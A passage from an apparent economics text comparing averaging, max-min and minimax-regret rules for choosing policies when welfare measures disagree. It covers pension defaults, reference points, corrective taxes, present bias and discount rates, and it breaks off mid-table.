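When the measures are equal at the status quo, nothing can displace an existing policy that is best on any single measure, because no reform or lottery over reforms can gain on that measure. Defenders of the existing policy can therefore block reform by getting one measure that ranks it best onto the employer's list. Q lacks this protection because it is not the best policy on either measure. A coin toss between P and R gains 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B on average, so an employer who can randomise would give up Q.

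She would also give up Q if she narrowed her weight set enough. If she accepts weights on A from 0.4 to 0.6, P's average gain over Q is at least 0.2 and R's is at least 0.4, so she adopts R. In general, she reforms only if some policy has an average gain under every weighting she accepts. This amounts to using Bewley's incomplete ranking and keeping the status quo when no reform ranks above it.

Comparing reforms with the status quo determines whether to reform but not which reform to adopt. Suppose one reform gains 1 on A and 8 on B, and another gains 2 on A and 3 on B. Both improve on the status quo, and the employer adopts the second because its smallest gain is 2, compared with 1 for the first.

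### When averaging and max-min agree

If one policy is the best on every measure, both rules allow the employer to choose it. It has the highest average under every weighting, so its lowest average is at least as high as any other policy's. Naik and Reck prove the converse, that only a policy best on every measure has the highest average under every weighting. If another policy does better on even one measure, it has the higher average when that measure gets all the weight.

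Such policies are rare, but a policy can come close. Suppose a fourth pension policy scored 9.9 on A and 8.9 on B. P scores higher on A, with 10, and R scores higher on B, with 9. But max-min would select the fourth policy, and so would averaging with any weight on A between about 0.014 and about 0.986.

Naik and Reck also give a condition under which a policy with the highest average under one weighting is also the max-min choice. Let ψ be a weighting in the weight set Ψ, and let w(x; ψ) be the average score of policy x under it. Define the drop

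D(x) = w(x; ψ) − min over ψ′ in Ψ of w(x; ψ′),

which is how far the policy's average can fall as the weights move from ψ to the worst acceptable weighting. A policy's floor is its average under ψ minus its drop. If one policy has both the highest average under ψ and the smallest drop, it must have the highest floor.

They write the drop in terms of disagreement. Let θ₀ be the measure that fits people's choices in the frame they actually face, and let V(x, θ) = u(x, θ₀) − u(x, θ) be the gap between a policy's score on that measure and its score on another. The drop is then the largest value, over ψ′ in Ψ, of

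Σ (ψ′(θ) − ψ(θ)) V(x, θ),

where the sum runs over all measures except θ₀. If the gaps are small, changing the weights makes little difference to the average, so the drop is small. With two measures and a range that extends κ on either side of ψ, the drop is simply κ times the size of the gap between the policy's two scores.

Suppose the employer improves Q so that it scores 7 on both measures. At even weights it averages 7, against 6 for P and R, and its drop is zero because its two scores are equal. The improved Q is therefore the max-min choice for every weight set that includes even weights. The max-min choice can still differ from the one her best guess favors. If she thinks A most likely deserves a weight of 0.7, P averages 7.6 at that weight, against 7 for the improved Q. But if she accepts weights from 0.4 to 1, P's floor is 5.2, so she chooses the improved Q under max-min.

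The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the original scores and a best guess of 0.7, P has the highest average and the largest gap, 8, so it fails the condition. But P is still the max-min choice unless she accepts a weight on A below 3/8.

Naik and Reck say their condition is more likely to hold when disagreement is small and the weight set is a close neighbourhood of ψ. With two measures, the size of the neighbourhood does not affect whether the condition holds, because κ multiplies every policy's gap equally and leaves the same policy with the smallest drop. The size does affect whether a policy that fails the condition can still be the max-min choice, as P can.

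If the employer can randomise, her max-min choice always has the highest average at the least favourable weights. Those weights change with the available policies, so they are not a fixed benchmark. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) prove a related result about uncertain facts in *Robust Social Decisions*. They assume that the available options form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of them is also available. An option then maximises expected utility under at least one of the plausible probabilities if no other option is better than it under all of them.

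### The lowest value in dollars

A global max-min designer may need only one number for each policy. Let ζ(x, θ) be the policy's equivalent variation on measure θ, its value in money compared with a baseline. If Naik and Reck's two conditions on the baseline hold, the person's welfare is

u(x, θ) = g(ζ(x, θ)),

where g is increasing and the same for every measure. Because g preserves order, the lowest welfare a policy can give is g applied to its lowest equivalent variation. The designer can therefore rank policies by their lowest equivalent variation without knowing g, the weights or any of the higher values.

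Naik and Reck point out that this gives a use for the bounds on equivalent variation that Bernheim and Rangel derived from dominance. Dominance alone cannot rank a policy worth between $100 and $110 against one worth between $40 and $2,000. With the extra conditions, a global max-min designer chooses the first because $100 is more than $40, no matter how plausible the $2,000 is. If her baseline is the status quo, she adopts a reform only if its lower bound is above zero.

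When the designer narrows the set of weights, the lower bound is no longer enough to choose a policy. Suppose one policy is worth $100 on both of two measures, and another is worth $40 on the first and $400 on the second. The designer accepts weights on the first measure from 0.4 to 0.6. If a dollar is always worth the same, the second policy guarantees an average of $184, and she chooses it. If she instead averages −1/v, where v is the dollar value, the second policy's worst-case average is the same as that of a policy worth $62.50 on both measures, so she chooses the policy worth $100. She now needs to know how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls, as well as each policy's value on each measure.

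### A vote that cannot change the outcome

The worst-case rule can also select the status quo because the planner knows how well it works and knows less about the alternative. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a planner who wants the highest average welfare and must decide whether to replace the status quo with a proposed policy. Everyone's welfare is measured on a common scale from 0 to 1, and nobody disputes the measure. Everyone must vote, and each person votes for the policy that is better for them. The planner knows how well off people are now and how they voted, but not how much they would gain or lose.

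Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.6 and 70 per cent vote for the proposal. Its supporters would end up between 0.6 and 1, and its opponents between 0 and 0.6. Average welfare under the proposal is therefore between 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

A max-min planner keeps the status quo because 0.42 is less than 0.6. More votes would not change this. In the worst case, supporters gain almost nothing and opponents lose everything, so the lowest possible average is below 0.6 if anyone votes against the proposal. Manski concludes that max-min always selects the status quo, though strictly a unanimous vote for the proposal is an exception, since everyone would then be better off.

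A planner who minimises her largest regret pays attention to the vote. If she keeps the status quo, she could miss a gain of up to 0.28. If she adopts the proposal, she could cause a loss of up to 0.18. So if she must choose one policy for everyone, she adopts the proposal. (If she could divide the population, she would put about 61 per cent of people under it.)

Comparing these two regrets amounts to checking whether the midpoint of the range, 0.65, is above 0.6. The planner therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian who expects average welfare under the proposal to equal the midpoint. If m is current average welfare and v is the proposal's share of the vote, the midpoint is (m + v)/2. This is greater than m exactly when v is greater than m, so both planners adopt the proposal when its vote share exceeds current average welfare.

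| Welfare now | Votes for | Range under the proposal | Majority rule | Max-min | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.42 to 0.88 | Adopt | Keep | Adopt |
| 0.6 | 99% | 0.594 to 0.996 | Adopt | Keep | Adopt |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.56 to 0.94 | Adopt | Keep | Keep |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 to 0.58 | Keep | Keep | Adopt |

Majority rule uses the same threshold however well off people already are. When welfare is 0.8, people have more to lose than to gain, and a 70 per cent vote is not enough under minimax regret. When welfare is 0.3, 40 per cent is enough. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure whose threshold rises with current welfare, and thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

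The max-min result depends on how little the planner assumes about the size of gains and losses. Assuming a limit on opponents' losses does not change it by itself, because supporters' gains could still be close to zero. But suppose she knows that every supporter would gain at least 0.05 and no opponent would lose more than 0.1. The proposal then changes average welfare by at least 0.05v − 0.1(1 − v), which is positive when v is above two thirds, so max-min becomes a two-thirds voting rule.

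### Adopting one person's beliefs

A planner who worries about the worst case may also end up relying on a single person's beliefs. These results concern beliefs about what will happen, not welfare measures.

Danan and colleagues study how a planner should combine the beliefs of people who each consider a range of probabilities plausible. In their example, the European Commission is choosing a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 per cent. The Commission could follow the principle that if both governments prefer one policy to another under all the probabilities they each find plausible, it must prefer that policy too. When the governments' interests differ enough, and the Commission gives weight to both, this principle limits it to probabilities that both accept, from 40 to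 50 per cent.

If the two ranges did not overlap, the Commission could follow this principle only by giving one government's interests no weight. Danan and colleagues therefore offer a weaker principle that applies only to policies whose possible outcomes everyone values the same way. It allows the Commission to use any weighted average of probabilities that at least one government finds plausible, here anything from 10 to 60 per cent.

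Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, asks which of the beliefs allowed by the weaker principle a planner would select if she feared that all of them were somewhat wrong. The planner uses Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule to judge each policy by its penalised worst case, and selects the beliefs under which the best policy has the highest value. Mudekereza proves that she always selects a single probability distribution that some individual already finds plausible, and never a compromise between different people's beliefs.

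Suppose one investment plan scores 10 if share prices rise and 2 if they fall, and another scores 3 if they rise and 9 if they fall. One adviser puts the chance of a rise at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.7. With the entropy penalty and λ = 5, the best plan is worth about 6.4 under the first adviser's belief, 6.1 under the second's and 5.1 under an even mixture. If the planner keeps the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges each plan by its worst case, the best plan is worth about 4.2. The first adviser's belief gives the highest value, so she adopts it. The mixture gives a lower value than either adviser's belief because each plan does well when one particular outcome is likely, and the mixture makes the two outcomes equally likely.

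The planner is cautious when she evaluates policies, but she selects beliefs by how good they make the best policy look. This is the opposite of using the least favourable weights. An employer who chose among welfare measures in the same way would adopt measure A because P's 10 is the highest score any policy has on either measure, which is a poor reason to think A is right. The adviser's belief is not a fixed benchmark either, since a different pair of plans could lead the planner to adopt the other adviser's belief.

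Mudekereza shows that the planner can combine people's beliefs if she follows the stronger principle. The result requires that people's tastes differ enough and that some of them share at least one belief. If she has to use all the beliefs they share, the weight she gives each person's best guess can still depend on the policy she is evaluating.

### Simplicity at the expense of evidence

A fixed benchmark makes decisions easy to explain and check. An employer who keeps the existing pension plan unless every measure favours a reform can announce this rule in advance, and the trustees can check that she followed it without agreeing on weights. Nobody can change the result by persuading her that one measure deserves a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.49. If she can rank policies by their lowest value in dollars, she also needs much less information about each one.

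But the benchmark also makes the employer ignore evidence that should matter. Suppose we again add 6 to every pension score on A, so that no option scores higher on B than on A, and studies convince her that A deserves a weight of 0.99. P then averages almost 16 and R averages 9. If she still counts every weighting as acceptable, she chooses R, and she will keep choosing it until she takes B off the list.

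Statisticians have found the same problem with medical and social programmes. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study problems in which even unlimited data would only narrow a treatment's effect to a range. They show that in a general class of these problems with normally distributed estimates, a planner can satisfy the max-min rule by ignoring all the data. For example, a planner who adopts a new treatment whenever its trial results are good enough will sometimes adopt a harmful one that did well by chance. If she judges her whole strategy by how it performs with the worst possible treatment, she does better never to adopt anything new.

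Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave a wide enough range of possibilities, infinitely many strategies achieve minimax regret, meaning they minimise the largest regret, and all of them involve choosing at random in some cases. The planner then needs another reason to pick one, such as a preference for randomising as little as possible.

The max-min employer can reply that evidence should change which weightings she accepts. If the studies lead her to accept only weights on A of at least 0.9, P's floor is 14.6 and she chooses P. This is a good reply, and it means the objection applies mainly to designers who never rule anything out. The objection also matters less for welfare measures than for medical treatments, because there is less evidence to ignore. The comparison with informed consumers provides some evidence, but a global max-min designer doesn't use it unless it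 rules out a measure.

Whether a benchmark is acceptable therefore depends on whether the employer could defend it without appealing to the worst case. For example, she might count a cost in full because she thinks workers who act as if it is real deserve the benefit of the doubt, or keep the existing plan because workers have arranged their finances around it. Setting every measure to zero at the status quo gives her no such reason, since it would protect P, Q or R equally well, whichever was the status quo. She can test her decision by scoring the policies again with a different baseline. If her choice changes, she needs to explain why the person is equally well off on every measure under the original baseline.

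## Default options, reference points and corrective taxes under both rules

An employer who sets a default contribution rate rarely has scores like those of P, Q and R. She can derive scores from how workers behave, and even a simple model of their behaviour shows where averaging and max-min lead to different defaults.

### A model with one cost

Let x be the contribution rate a worker ends up with and x* the rate that suits her best, both in percentage points above or below some central rate. She loses (x − x*)²/2 from ending up at x. She also acts as if leaving the default, d, meant a further loss of 2. She keeps the default if it is within 2 points of x*, because her loss from keeping it is then at most 2. Otherwise she switches to x*.

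The first measure counts the cost of 2 as real, and the second counts it as a mistake that does not affect the worker's welfare. Let ψ be the weight on the first measure. A worker who keeps the default scores −(d − x*)²/2 on both measures. A worker who switches scores −2 on the first and 0 on the second, for a weighted average of −2ψ.

If the employer knows x*, she should make it the default. The worker then gets her best rate without filling in any forms and scores 0 on both measures, the highest possible score on either. A default 1 point away lowers the worker's score by 0.5 on both. A default 3 points away makes her switch. If ψ is 0, switching does her no harm, so this default ties with the one at x*. Naik and Reck point out that the tie depends on being certain that the switching cost is purely a mistake. If the employer has any doubt, only the default at x* is best.

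Usually workers differ and the employer can't tell them apart. Suppose x* is normally distributed across workers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 68 per cent of them are within 2 points of 0 and will keep a default there. They lose 0.58 each on average, which comes to 0.40 per worker over the whole workforce. The other 32 per cent switch, so the average score is about

−0.40 − 0.63ψ.

The employer could instead choose a default so extreme that everybody switches, which yields −2ψ. Workers who would have switched anyway are equally well off under either default, so the choice depends only on the 68 per cent who would have kept the central one. The extreme default moves them to better rates, which gains them 0.58 each on average, at a real cost of 2ψ each. An averaging employer therefore prefers the extreme default if ψ is below about 0.29. No default between the central and the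 extreme one is better than both.

The threshold falls as the apparent cost rises, from 0.32 at a cost of 0.5 to 0.19 at a cost of 8. Goldin and Reck simulate a case equivalent to a cost of 8 and report a threshold of about 0.2. The threshold also falls when workers are more alike, because a central default then suits nearly everyone fairly well. If the standard deviation is 1 and the cost is still 2, the threshold is again 0.19.

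### The max-min default

Counting the cost as real never raises a worker's score, so every default scores worst at the highest weight ψ in the employer's set. Suppose her best guess for ψ is 0.2. If she averages, she chooses the extreme default, which scores −0.40 against −0.52 for the central one. If she uses max-min and accepts weights from 0.1 to 0.4, she evaluates both defaults at 0.4 and chooses the central one, which scores −0.65 against −0.80 for the extreme one.

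If she accepts every weight, she evaluates everything at ψ = 1, where her measure of a worker's welfare is what the worker's own choices maximise. The central default then guarantees −1.03 and the extreme default only −2.

Naik and Reck prove a general version for quadratic losses and normally distributed ideal rates. Max-min selects the central default if it has the highest average under some weighting inside the weight set, and the extreme default if it does so under none. They also consider an employer who starts from a best guess ψ that favours the extreme default and accepts any weight within κ of it. She switches to the central default when κ exceeds

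Λ / (γ(1 − p)) − ψ,

where γ is the apparent cost, p is the share of workers who leave the central default, and Λ is the loss from unsuitable rates under that default, averaged over the whole workforce. With the numbers above, the first term is 0.40/(2 × 0.68), or 0.29. An employer whose best guess is 0.1 therefore gives up the extreme default once she allows for errors larger than 0.19. Widening the set never moves her in the opposite direction.

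An employer who averages over the two measures but penalises variance also leans towards the central default, because the measures differ less under it. They differ by 2 per worker under the extreme default, where everybody switches, and by 0.63 under the central one, where 32 per cent do, so the extreme default has about ten times the variance. If she subtracts half the variance from each average, she prefers the extreme default only when ψ is below about 0.14.

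### What pension records imply

Goldin and Reck fitted a model of this kind to contribution records from a firm that added 50 cents to every dollar its employees contributed, up to 6 per cent of salary. At the median salary of $40,000, employees behaved as if leaving the default cost them $2,028 on average. In the fitted model, 40 per cent of employees have no apparent cost, and a tenth have one above $6,000.

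If the employer can only choose a default between 0 and 15 per cent, the best choice is 6 per cent, however much of the cost is real. This supports an earlier result from Bernheim and colleagues, who compared several explanations of why people stick to defaults and found a reasonably robust case for setting the default at the highest rate the employer matches. In their 2011 working paper, they had found a similar case for a default of zero and warned that virtually any rate could be best under some combination of theory and view of welfare.

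The answer changes if the employer can make everyone choose. Goldin and Reck find that she should require a choice if the real cost is less than 8 per cent of the apparent cost, or about $162 for the average employee. The table gives the average annual loss at the median salary, relative to giving everyone their preferred rate at no cost.

| Policy | None of the cost is real | All of it is real | Every share equally likely |
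|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 6 per cent | $160 | $200 | $160 |
| Everyone must choose | $0 | $1,760 | $920 |

An employer who uses max-min and rules nothing out chooses the 6 per cent default, and so does an averaging employer who thinks every share equally likely. The two employers disagree if the evidence points to a very low share without excluding a higher one. Goldin and Reck think the evidence does point to a low share. At the median employee's wage of $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' pay. If opting out takes two hours, employees would have to value their time at about $80 an hour for the 6 per cent default to be better.

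An averaging employer who accepts this argument will make everyone choose. If she thinks 1 per cent of the cost is real, roughly the share Bernheim and colleagues assumed in some of their models, she expects to save about $140 per employee. A max-min employer will make everyone choose only if every share she considers possible is below 8 per cent.

The argument from hours depends on the size of the apparent cost. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2019) estimated a model in which employees adjust their saving over time, and put the cost of opting out at about $250. Eight per cent of that is $20, about an hour's pay, so two hours of paperwork would justify the default. But a smaller cost would also raise the threshold, perhaps to as much as a third of the cost, or about $83. That is more than four hours' pay, and the argument for making everyone choose would work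 again. An employer who isn't sure which estimate to use therefore can't rely on the number of hours alone.

Experiments can help explain why people stick to defaults. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, mainly because of impatience and the mental effort of comparing savings plans. An employer who accepts this explanation still has to decide how much of that effort counts as a loss of welfare.

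Making everyone choose has two further risks. The first is that some workers may never respond. Suppose the employer in the simple model sets an extreme default of 10, and one worker in fifty ignores it. These workers lose an average of 52 each, which lowers the workforce's average score by about 1. The central default would lower it by only 0.43, even if ψ were 0. Bernheim and colleagues raised this objection to taxing people who keep the default. Goldin and Reck reply that it does not apply if the employer removes the default, for example by requiring new employees to choose a rate before they start work.

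The second risk is that workers choose badly. Goldin and Reck estimate that if workers who make an active choice save about 7 per cent too little, making everyone choose is no longer the best policy, even if none of the apparent burden of opting out is real. As the error grows, the best default rises above 6 per cent and eventually reaches the maximum of 15. Making everyone choose is therefore best only if workers are very wrong about the burden of opting out but nearly right about how much to save.

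### Minimising opt-outs

In 2003 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested, as a rule of thumb, choosing the default that the fewest people will leave. In the simple model this is the central default. In *Optimal Default Options* (2020), Bernheim and Mueller Gastell ask when the rule works more generally, and they get a simple answer by letting the cost of switching become very small.

Only people whose ideal rates are very close to a default then keep it, and their ideal rates are spread almost evenly around it. The loss from keeping the default is zero for someone whose ideal rate equals it and the full apparent cost, γ, for someone at the edge of the group. The loss rises with the square of the distance between the ideal rate and the default, so it averages γ/3. Each person who keeps the default avoids a real cost of ψγ. The employer should therefore want many people to keep the default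 if ψ is above one third and few if it is below. In the simple model the threshold is slightly lower, at 0.29, because the ideal rates of people who keep the central default cluster near it.

Unlike earlier results, this argument doesn't require ideal rates to be symmetrically distributed. It also allows workers to differ in how costly they find switching and how much they exaggerate that cost. Suppose a worker's real cost is c, which is a share s of the apparent cost. The employer then gives that worker's decision to keep the default a weight of c(1 − 1/(3s)). The weight is negative when s is below one third, and the employer would rather those workers opt out. If costs and exaggeration are unrelated to the rates workers prefer and to how quickly their losses grow, the employer can just count opt-outs.

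Employer matching strengthens the case for minimising opt-outs. Many workers want to contribute exactly 6 per cent because the match stops there, and they lose nothing by keeping a 6 per cent default. If they make up half of those who keep it, the average loss falls from γ/3 to γ/6, and the threshold for ψ falls to one sixth. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell prove that as the cost of switching shrinks towards zero, such workers come to make up most of those who keep the default, and the employer should minimise opt-outs, weighted by their real cost, however much people exaggerate that cost. This helps to explain why the threshold in the pension records was only 8 per cent. Another reason is that many employees had apparent switching costs far larger than anything they could lose by keeping a 6 per cent default.

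Bernheim and Mueller Gastell doubt that ψ always has a true value to discover. They look instead for defaults that do well both when the designer treats the exaggeration as a mistake and when she accepts workers' own valuation. Under the second view, people who keep a default avoid γ and lose only γ/3, so minimising opt-outs is always approximately right when costs are small. The two views lead to the same default if everyone's real share is the same and above one third, but they may conflict if it is lower. A max-min employer who accepts every weight always follows the second view.

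An employer who thinks her workers save too little has a reason to set a higher default. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that, for small costs, the best default lies between the mean ideal rate and one standard deviation above it if ideal rates are normally distributed, losses are symmetric and workers don't exaggerate the cost too much. In the simple model, that range is 0 to 2. The best default rises as she gives more weight to the extra saving, but it never reaches the extreme default.

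### Reference points

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as a statutory retirement age, and they tend to mind falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it. Economists call this loss aversion and disagree about whether it is a mistake. Naik and Reck use a version of a model by Reck and Arthur Seibold in which one measure of welfare includes the feeling of loss and the other leaves it out.

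Suppose a person has an income of 10 and can buy a good at 0.1 per unit. Leaving aside feelings of loss, her utility from x units is ln x plus the money she has left, so buying 10 units is best for her. The designer can make any affordable combination her reference point, such as 20 units of the good and 8 in money. If she ends up with less of either than the reference point, she feels a loss equal to half the utility of the shortfall.

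A second version of the model assumes diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional unit of shortfall hurts less than the one before. The felt loss is now half the square root of the utility of the shortfall. The table shows how far her welfare falls below its maximum with these functions, depending on whether the felt loss counts toward welfare.

| Units in the reference point | Basic version: feeling ignored | Basic version: feeling counted | Diminishing sensitivity: feeling ignored | Diminishing sensitivity: feeling counted |
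|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

In the basic version, loss aversion makes her buy 15 units, which is too many, whether the reference point is 20, 40 or 90. A higher reference point only adds to her feeling of loss. With diminishing sensitivity, she buys all 20 units when the reference point is 20. When it is 40, avoiding the loss would be too expensive and a slightly larger shortfall hardly feels worse, so she buys about 12. That is close to the right amount, but she feels a large loss.

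Like an extreme default, an extreme reference point therefore prevents a mistake if the feeling doesn't count but does a lot of harm if the feeling counts. When the designer knows that 10 units are best, she should choose a reference point of 10 under either rule. If she didn't know what was best for each person, an extreme reference point could have the highest average score when ψ is low enough. Naik and Reck expect max-min to rule it out once the set of weights includes higher values, as it does the extreme default. In both models, the moderate policy scores similarly on the two measures.

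Designers have less control over reference points than over defaults. Naik and Reck acknowledge that economists disagree about how reference points form, and that the model probably gives the designer unrealistic power over them. If the designer could set a reference point below what people can afford, she would set it as low as possible so that nobody felt a loss.

### Corrective taxes

A government can also leave the options alone and change their prices. Let a(x) be a person's welfare from drinking x cans of soda a week, after she has paid for them, on the measure that treats her craving as a mistake. Let V(x) be the disagreement, which is how much higher the other measure scores the same x. She acts on the second measure, so when she faces a tax T(x) she maximises

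a(x) + V(x) − T(x).

The government returns the revenue as a lump sum, so a designer who averages wants her to maximise a(x) + ψV(x), where ψ is the weight on the craving being a real preference. The person will do this if T(x) equals (1 − ψ)V(x), give or take a constant. The tax on the next can is therefore

T′(x) = (1 − ψ)V′(x).

For the soda drinker in the earlier example, two cans are best if the craving is a mistake and six if it is a real preference. Suppose that on each measure her loss in dollars is one eighth of the squared difference between the number of cans she drinks and the best number. V then rises by $1 with each can. If ψ is 0.4, the tax is 60 cents a can and she drinks 3.6 cans, the number with the highest average score.

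A max-min designer wants her to maximise a(x) plus the lowest value of ψV(x) over the weight set. If V(x) is positive, the smallest ψ gives the lowest value, so the designer taxes her as if the craving had the smallest weight in the set. If V(x) is negative, the largest ψ gives the lowest value, and the tax is lower. The sign of V depends on how welfare levels on the two measures compare. The table shows the results for a designer who accepts weights from 0.2 to 0.6.

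| Cans at which the measures give equal welfare | Worst ψ | Tax on the next can | Cans she drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 80 cents | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 below four cans, 0.2 above | 40 cents up to four cans, then 80 cents | 4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 40 cents | 4.4 |

In the first row, soda gives her pleasure, but whether that pleasure counts is disputed, and going without soda causes her no discomfort. The worst case is that the pleasure doesn't count. In the last row, she has a craving that only six cans would remove. Whether that discomfort counts is disputed, and the worst case is that it does. Someone who accepted every weight would tax each can at the full $1 in the first row and not at all in the last.

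The person's purchases can't show which row is right, because the three cases differ only by a constant in V. An averaging designer doesn't need to know, since her tax depends only on V′, but a max-min designer has to decide whether the craving is a pleasure or a discomfort before she can set the tax.

Naik and Reck set the max-min tax at zero where V is zero, and suggest that if another policy, such as a good default, has already made the disagreement small, the corrective tax should be small too. This is right if the two measures agree over a whole range of choices, but wrong if V only passes through zero, as it does at four cans in the second row, where the tax jumps from 40 to 80 cents. The formula also assumes that people understand the tax, since a tax they misjudge would change the size of their mistake.

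The same formula gives a fine for keeping a pension default. In the simple model, V is −2 for a worker who switches and 0 for one who doesn't, so the tax on switching should be −2(1 − ψ), which is a subsidy. A fine of 2(1 − ψ) for keeping the default has the same effect if the employer returns the revenue equally to everyone. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell derive an equivalent fine and show that, with it in place, an averaging employer should choose approximately the default that minimises opt-outs, even if workers greatly exaggerate the cost of switching. If ψ is 0.1, the fine is 1.8 and the central default scores −0.17, which is better than the extreme default (−0.20) or the central default without a fine (−0.46).

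Such a fine works only if the burden is the paperwork. If the hard part is deciding how much to save, workers may avoid the fine by changing their rate slightly without thinking about it. Since V is never positive here, a max-min employer bases the fine on the highest weight ψ she accepts. If she accepts every weight, she keeps the central default and charges no fine.

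## Present bias and unknown discount rates under both rules

A worker may plan to start saving more next year and then, when next year arrives, prefer to put it off again. Economists call this present bias, or present focus if they don't want to assume it's a mistake. A designer choosing a savings plan for the worker must decide whether to judge it by the worker's earlier preferences or her later ones.

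### One person at different dates

Naik and Reck treat the date from which the person judges a plan as the frame. Her life has periods 1 to T, and μ(x(t)) is her flow utility in period t, meaning how well that period goes for her. At date 0, before any of it has started, she scores a plan x as

u(x, 0) = β Σ δ^t μ(x(t)).

Here δ is the discount factor, which makes later periods count for less if it is below 1, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Once she is living in period τ, she gives that period its full weight and still multiplies the others by β. Her score is then

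u(x, τ) = u(x, 0) + (1 − β) δ^τ μ(x(τ)).

So each present-focused self scores a plan as the date-0 self does, but adds a bonus for its own period. Ranking plans by u(x, 0) is called the long-run view.

Suppose a worker has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and her life has two periods of equal length, work and retirement. Low saving gives her a flow utility of 8 while working and 4 in retirement, and high saving gives her 1 and 12.

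| Plan | Long-run self | Working self | Retired self | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low saving | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| High saving | 6.5 | 7 | 12.5 | 6.5 |

Only the working self prefers low saving. If flow utility is never negative, the bonus is never negative, so each plan gets its lowest score from the long-run self. A max-min employer who accepts every weighting therefore ranks plans as the long-run self does and chooses high saving.

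An employer who averages reaches the same view if she gives the working and retired selves equal weight. Low saving then averages 9 and high saving 9.75, each 1.5 times its long-run score. In general, equal weights make the bonuses add up to a multiple of the long-run score, so the choice is the same however much weight the long-run self also gets. Naik and Reck point out that this justifies the long-run view without assuming that present focus is a mistake. Equal weights are also easier to defend here than for measures A and B, because periods of equal length can be counted. If the employer gave the working self more than 60 per cent of the weight and the retired self the rest, she would choose low saving.

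The equal-weights result holds only if β is the same at every age. Suppose instead that the worker is present-focused only while she works, and once retired scores plans as the long-run self does. With equal weights on the two selves, low saving averages 8 and high saving 6.75. The employer then has to decide how much the younger self's impatience should count.

The result also needs the odd assumption that each self cares about periods that are already over. In the usual model, people at any date care only about the present and the future. If the retired self ignored her working life, equal weights would count retirement 1.5 times as heavily as work, and the average would no longer match the long-run view. Naik and Reck make the assumption partly to avoid another problem with the usual model. If the last self cares only about the last period, dominance can never rule out a plan that saves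 everything for that period. They admit that preferences about the past are philosophically confusing, but they define welfare by the whole plan a person would commit to, which includes every period.

### A justification or an artefact?

The max-min argument for the long-run view is weaker than the argument from equal weights. Suppose we subtract 10 from flow utility in both periods. None of the selves changes her ranking of the two plans, because both plans lose the same amount on any given measure. But low saving now scores −4 for the long-run self, −5 for the working self and −7 for the retired self, while high saving scores −3.5, −8 and −2.5. The lowest score is −7 under low saving and −8 under high saving, so the max-min employer switches to low saving. Subtracting any number above 2 would have the same effect.

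Negative flow utility is plausible. If zero means a period no better than not living through it, a painful illness could fall below zero, and the present-focused self would then score the plan lower than the long-run self does.

Even if flow utility is always positive, the result depends on a questionable comparison of levels. Take a steady life with a flow utility of 6 in both periods. The long-run self scores it 6, and each present-focused self scores it 9. It is hard to see why the same life should be 50% better merely because the person judges it from within. If the employer multiplies the long-run scores by 1.5, all three measures give every steady life the same score. The long-run scores of the two savings plans become 9 and 9.75, so the lowest scores are 8 for low saving (from the retired self) and 7 for high saving (from the working self). She therefore chooses low saving, and subtracting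 a constant from flow utility does not change her choice.

Naik and Reck leave open whether the max-min result is a new justification for the long-run view or an artefact of how one compares welfare levels. The rescaled example suggests it is an artefact. Naik and Reck add that the question does not matter for a designer who accepts only weightings that treat the present-focused selves equally. All such weightings rank plans as the long-run self does, so averaging and max-min agree.

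### Discounting for other generations

The long-run self still discounts the future, and a government planning for the next two centuries has to decide how much it should do so, which is partly an ethical question. Under a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, the discount rate for future consumption is ρ + ηg. Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts later people's welfare simply because it comes later. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent for ρ in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, while William Nordhaus, who criticised the review, used 3 per cent. If η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, their discount rates are 2.1 and 5 per cent.

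Research could narrow the range for g, but not for ρ. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) reports a survey that asked 2,160 economists which discount rate to use for climate projects. Their answers had a mean of 3.96 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Fifty especially distinguished economists disagreed just as much.

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, study how a planner could combine such views. Let x(t) be the benefit in year t, and let each expert have a discount factor δ, equal to 1/1.01 for a rate of 1 per cent. Chambers and Echenique consider three criteria:

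- Under unanimity, one stream of benefits is at least as good as another only if Σ δ^t x(t) is at least as high for every expert's δ. This is dominance, with discount factors as the measures.
- Under averaging, the planner multiplies x(t) by the weighted average of δ^t across experts, then adds up the years.
- Under max-min, a stream is worth the lowest value of (1 − δ) Σ δ^t x(t) for any expert. The factor 1 − δ ensures that a constant benefit has the same value at every rate.

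The published paper also includes max-min with a weight set, a rule that takes the lowest weighted average over a set of weightings.

### Averaging favours the lowest rate

Averaging discount factors gives a different result from averaging discount rates. The table shows today's value of a future $1 at 1 and 7 per cent, the ends of the range that American officials have recommended for projects affecting several generations. The last column shows the single rate that would produce the equally weighted average of the two values.

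| Years ahead | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
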